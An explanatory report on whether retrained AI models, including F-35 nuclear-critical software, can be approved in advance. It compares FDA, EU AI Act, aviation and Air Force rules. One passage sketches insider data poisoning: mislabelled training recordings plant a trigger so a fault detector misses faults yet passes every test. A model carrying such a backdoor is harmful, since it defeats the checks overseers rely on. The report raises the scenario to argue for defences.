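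In the *impact assessment*, the maker of a medical device must weigh the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together before making any of them. The Air Force's software manual also addresses accumulated changes, but it leaves the Safety Center to decide when there have been too many.

If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker must record the failure and may not release the model. The maker can repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, a maker could keep testing until a substandard model passed by luck. If each such model has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is about 23 percent, assuming fresh test data each time. The rule does not fully prevent this, because a maker could train five candidates and formally test them all. The FDA therefore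 also asks how the maker will avoid learning too much about test data it reuses.

### A hypothetical patient monitor

One example in the guidance is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings suggest the patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer of them, and the share of real emergencies it detects may fall below the original's by no more than a small margin fixed in advance.

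In one scenario the retrained model meets both conditions. The maker updates the instructions, informs hospitals, files the results in its own records and releases the new version. It does not have to send the results to the FDA first.

In another scenario, the retrained model performs no better on either measure, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The maker has to apply again, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and because doctors would use the device differently. The same issue could arise with the F-35 if engineers retrained a model to identify radars and found that it could also predict when a missile battery was about to fire. A pilot might act very differently on a prediction, and tests of identification would not measure how often the predictions were right.

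The FDA has authorised change control plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive. The devices in its guidance are all hypothetical, so they show how the agency wants the system to work, not how well it has protected patients. Lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current edition of the guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new application.

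### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule with less outside control. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must show in a conformity assessment that the systems meet the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after it enters the market, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation "shall not constitute a substantial modification". The quoted wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July.

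That sentence might not cover a frozen model that engineers retrain and reinstall, since the system does not continue to learn while in use. The Act's general definition probably exempts planned retraining anyway, because it limits substantial modifications to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The definition's grammar leaves unclear whether a planned change to the system's purpose is also exempt.

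The Act also lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. For those systems, "approved in advance" can mean that the provider approved its own plan, whereas the FDA reads the plan and can refuse it.

A certificate issued by an outside body expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. The Air Force could usefully copy this rule, since its manual sets no maximum interval between independent checks of an unchanged nuclear part.

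None of this applies in practice yet, so the exemption has no track record. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation moved the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, which negotiators had agreed in the provisional deal described in Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. The exemption would not cover an allied F-35 in any case, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

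### Why civil aviation starts with frozen models

Civil aviation is closer to the F-35's situation, and its regulators have been more cautious. They have concentrated on models that engineers train on the ground and freeze before use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They exclude systems that learn in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's section on requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's exemption for planned changes is in a different section, so it does not automatically apply to aviation.

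EASA has not ruled out retraining a model on the ground, but it has not offered a simpler way to approve the result. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) warned that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates. It said that configuration control, change management and monitoring in service, among other things, need evidence in proportion to the risk. The paper does not describe a way to approve a retrained model before it exists. A manufacturer would presumably have to treat the retrained model as a changed configuration and show again that it performs its function safely.

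EASA is widening the range of techniques it considers. Its draft concept paper, published in June and open for comment until 12 August, covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). The ECA, the European pilots' association, is wary of any relaxation. It argued in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that labelling a system "AI" does not justify controlling or understanding it less.

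The industry standard that should supply the technical detail is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment, have worked on it jointly since 2019. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave a publication target of June 2026. At the time, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

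The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before use and do not adapt afterwards. Civil aviation ranks airborne software from level A, where an error could cause a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft excludes levels A and B. These levels do not translate directly into the Air Force's nuclear categories, but it is hard to see how software that can ready a nuclear bomb could rank as low as C.

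The slides describe a model in service as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". On that view, a retrained model is a different piece of software, and the old model's qualification does not transfer to it. The developer could reuse the process and perhaps much of the data, but would have to show that the new model meets the objectives.

The US Federal Aviation Administration hosted the meeting where the committee presented these slides. Hosting it shows interest in the standard but does not commit the agency to accepting it, let alone to approving retraining in advance.

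### The Air Force's advice on learned functions

In October 2022, the US Air Force's Center of Excellence for Airworthiness issued *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, an advisory on judging whether aircraft with learned functions are safe to fly. It applies to every aircraft the service owns, leases or uses, including the F-35A.

The advisory does not ban learned models from safety-critical functions, but it warns that they typically fail to meet all the usual expectations for software verification, because engineers designed the verification methods for programs whose behaviour is defined in advance. A programme office that wants to use a learned model may need a special system architecture and its own version of the airworthiness criteria. The advisory tells offices to consult the Air Force's specialists early in development.

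The advisory's grouping of neural networks with "non-deterministic algorithms" is too broad, because a frozen network can be built to give the same answer every time it receives the same input. Non-determinism is a problem mainly for models that learn in service or use random numbers. The stronger point is that testing may be insufficient even when a model's answers are repeatable, because testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs.

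The U.S. Air Force advisory does not mention retraining. Each programme negotiates its own criteria, so a programme office could propose a change control plan as part of them, and the advisory does not forbid this. Approval would cover only whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and the Safety Center would have to decide separately whether the changes could affect nuclear surety.

### Would advance approval work for nuclear critical software?

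The Air Force's rules for continuous delivery are already a form of advance approval, but they depend on the changing software being unable to affect the nuclear part. A bad update might hamper a conventional mission, but it should leave the bomb as safe as before. A change control plan for nuclear-critical software could not rely on that isolation, because the update would change the nuclear function itself, so approval would depend entirely on the tests.

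Approving changes in advance still has some advantages. Agreeing the tests beforehand makes them harder to relax later. This matters in a programme that has repeatedly released software late, because a developer behind schedule has an incentive to argue that a narrow failure is good enough. If the model is frozen, reloading the old parameters also restores the previous model exactly. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

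Designers can also limit the harm a bad update could do. The hypothetical fault detector that could only make the bomb safe could run beside a conventional detector, with either able to send the make-safe command. Retraining the learned detector could not then cause the pair to miss a fault that the conventional one would have caught alone. The worst result would usually be an unnecessary make-safe command, which the Air Force treats mainly as a reliability problem. This is the strongest case for advance approval inside the nuclear part, but it holds only if the learned detector cannot slow or block the conventional one, and if nobody later weakens the conventional one because the learned one seems to work well.

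The case against advance approval is stronger. Under an FDA plan, the maker collects the data, retrains the model, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The model's developers should not see the test data, but the testers can work for the same company. The Air Force's manual requires more than a developer's own testing for nuclear critical software, and it bars continuous delivery of that software for the same reason. The dispute over the F-35A's verification showed that independence is hard to achieve even when the rules require it.

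The Air Force could have independent verifiers hold the test data and run the tests on each new version. That would answer the objection, but it would eliminate most of the time saved by a change control plan. The parties already agree on a list of certification tasks before work begins, so the plan would mainly spare them from negotiating a new list each time.

Sabotage is a more fundamental problem. Suppose an insider adds a few hundred mislabelled recordings to the training data, so that the fault detector misses faults whenever one sensor shows a particular unusual value. If that value never appears in the test data, the sabotaged model can score as well as one trained on clean data, and so pass every comparison with the original version and every limit on negative flips. More test cases would help only if one of them contained that value.

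The FDA addresses this danger in its guidance by asking what controls a maker has against malicious changes to the training and test data, and how the maker manages cybersecurity during updates. But these controls restrict access, so they offer little protection against someone who is allowed to edit the data. In the Air Force's most demanding check, independent verifiers have to look for sabotage in the software they are about to certify. A reviewer who approves a plan in advance cannot do that, because the training data does not exist yet. The aviation standard would not help either, since the draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented leaves information security out of the first edition.

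Medical regulators also rely on data about how a device performs after an update. Hospitals use patient monitors every day, so a maker can compare false alarms and missed emergencies before and after a change and withdraw a bad version. Squadrons almost never use an aircraft's nuclear functions outside exercises and tests. A fault in them could go unnoticed for years, and until someone found it, there would be no reason to restore the old version.

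Finally, the FDA and the Air Force tolerate very different levels of risk. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, so it can accept a slightly lower detection rate in exchange for far fewer false alarms. A margin of one percentage point would allow 10,000 extra misses in a million emergencies. Showing that a retrained model meets the Air Force's one-in-a-million limit on accidental prearm commands would require an enormous number of trials for each version.

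FDA-style advance approval should therefore not extend to nuclear critical software. Extending it would require changing the manual, and the software would still have to be checked for sabotage after each retraining.

### An illustrative plan for an isolated model

Advance approval is more promising for a model that identifies enemy radars and has no connection to the nuclear functions. The table illustrates what a change control plan for such a model might contain. The Air Force has not published a plan of this kind, and the numbers are invented.

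| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The Safety Center has approved the model's isolation. Nothing the model produces reaches the nuclear software, even indirectly through navigation data. |
| Permitted changes | New parameters that add up to five radars or correct the identification of known ones |
| Changes that need a new review | New sensor inputs, a larger network, new display symbols or any learning in flight |
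| Training data | A record of who collected and labelled each recording, with a second person approving every addition |
| Test data | Recordings that a government team holds and partly replaces every few months |
| Performance tests | Comparison with the original and previous versions, a limit on negative flips, and a separate pass mark for each of the 20 most dangerous missile systems |
| Aircraft tests | Limits on processor time and memory, followed by the automated nuclear safety regression tests |
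| If a test fails | Nobody loads the new version, and the developer reports the failure to the programme office |
| Delivery | A digitally signed file that the jet checks at start-up |
| Way back | The squadron keeps the previous version and reloads it if pilots report a serious misidentification |
| Expiry | The approval ends after ten updates or twelve months, whichever comes first |

The most important entry is the precondition that the model's isolation be approved. The F-35 may not meet it, because Lockheed Martin built its experimental radar model into the sensor fusion software. Without approved isolation, the plan would save much less time.

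The pass marks also need care, because strict-sounding rules can reject nearly every good model. Suppose the plan covers 20 dangerous systems and requires 95 percent confidence that the model misses each one less than once in 100 signals. The simplest test allows no misses in 299 recordings of each system. But a model that misses only one signal in 1,000 would have a 74 percent chance of passing for one system and about a 0.25 percent chance of passing for all 20. Allowing up to three misses in 773 recordings of each system would give the same confidence about each one and raise the good model's chance of passing all 20 tests to about 85 percent.

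That test would use almost 15,500 recordings. If each took one second to replay, a single test rig would need a little over four hours, and the regression tests would add to that. A retrained model could be ready for the next day's flights but probably not for the next flight, even though the retraining took only minutes. Running several rigs in parallel would shorten the wait, but the F-35 programme is already short of test capacity.

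Pilots would also need to know what had changed. The FDA wants makers to tell users about differences in performance. A hospital can take several days to read such a notice, but a pilot might have only the briefing before a flight. The most useful notice would therefore be a short list of the radars that the new version identifies differently, including any it identifies less reliably.
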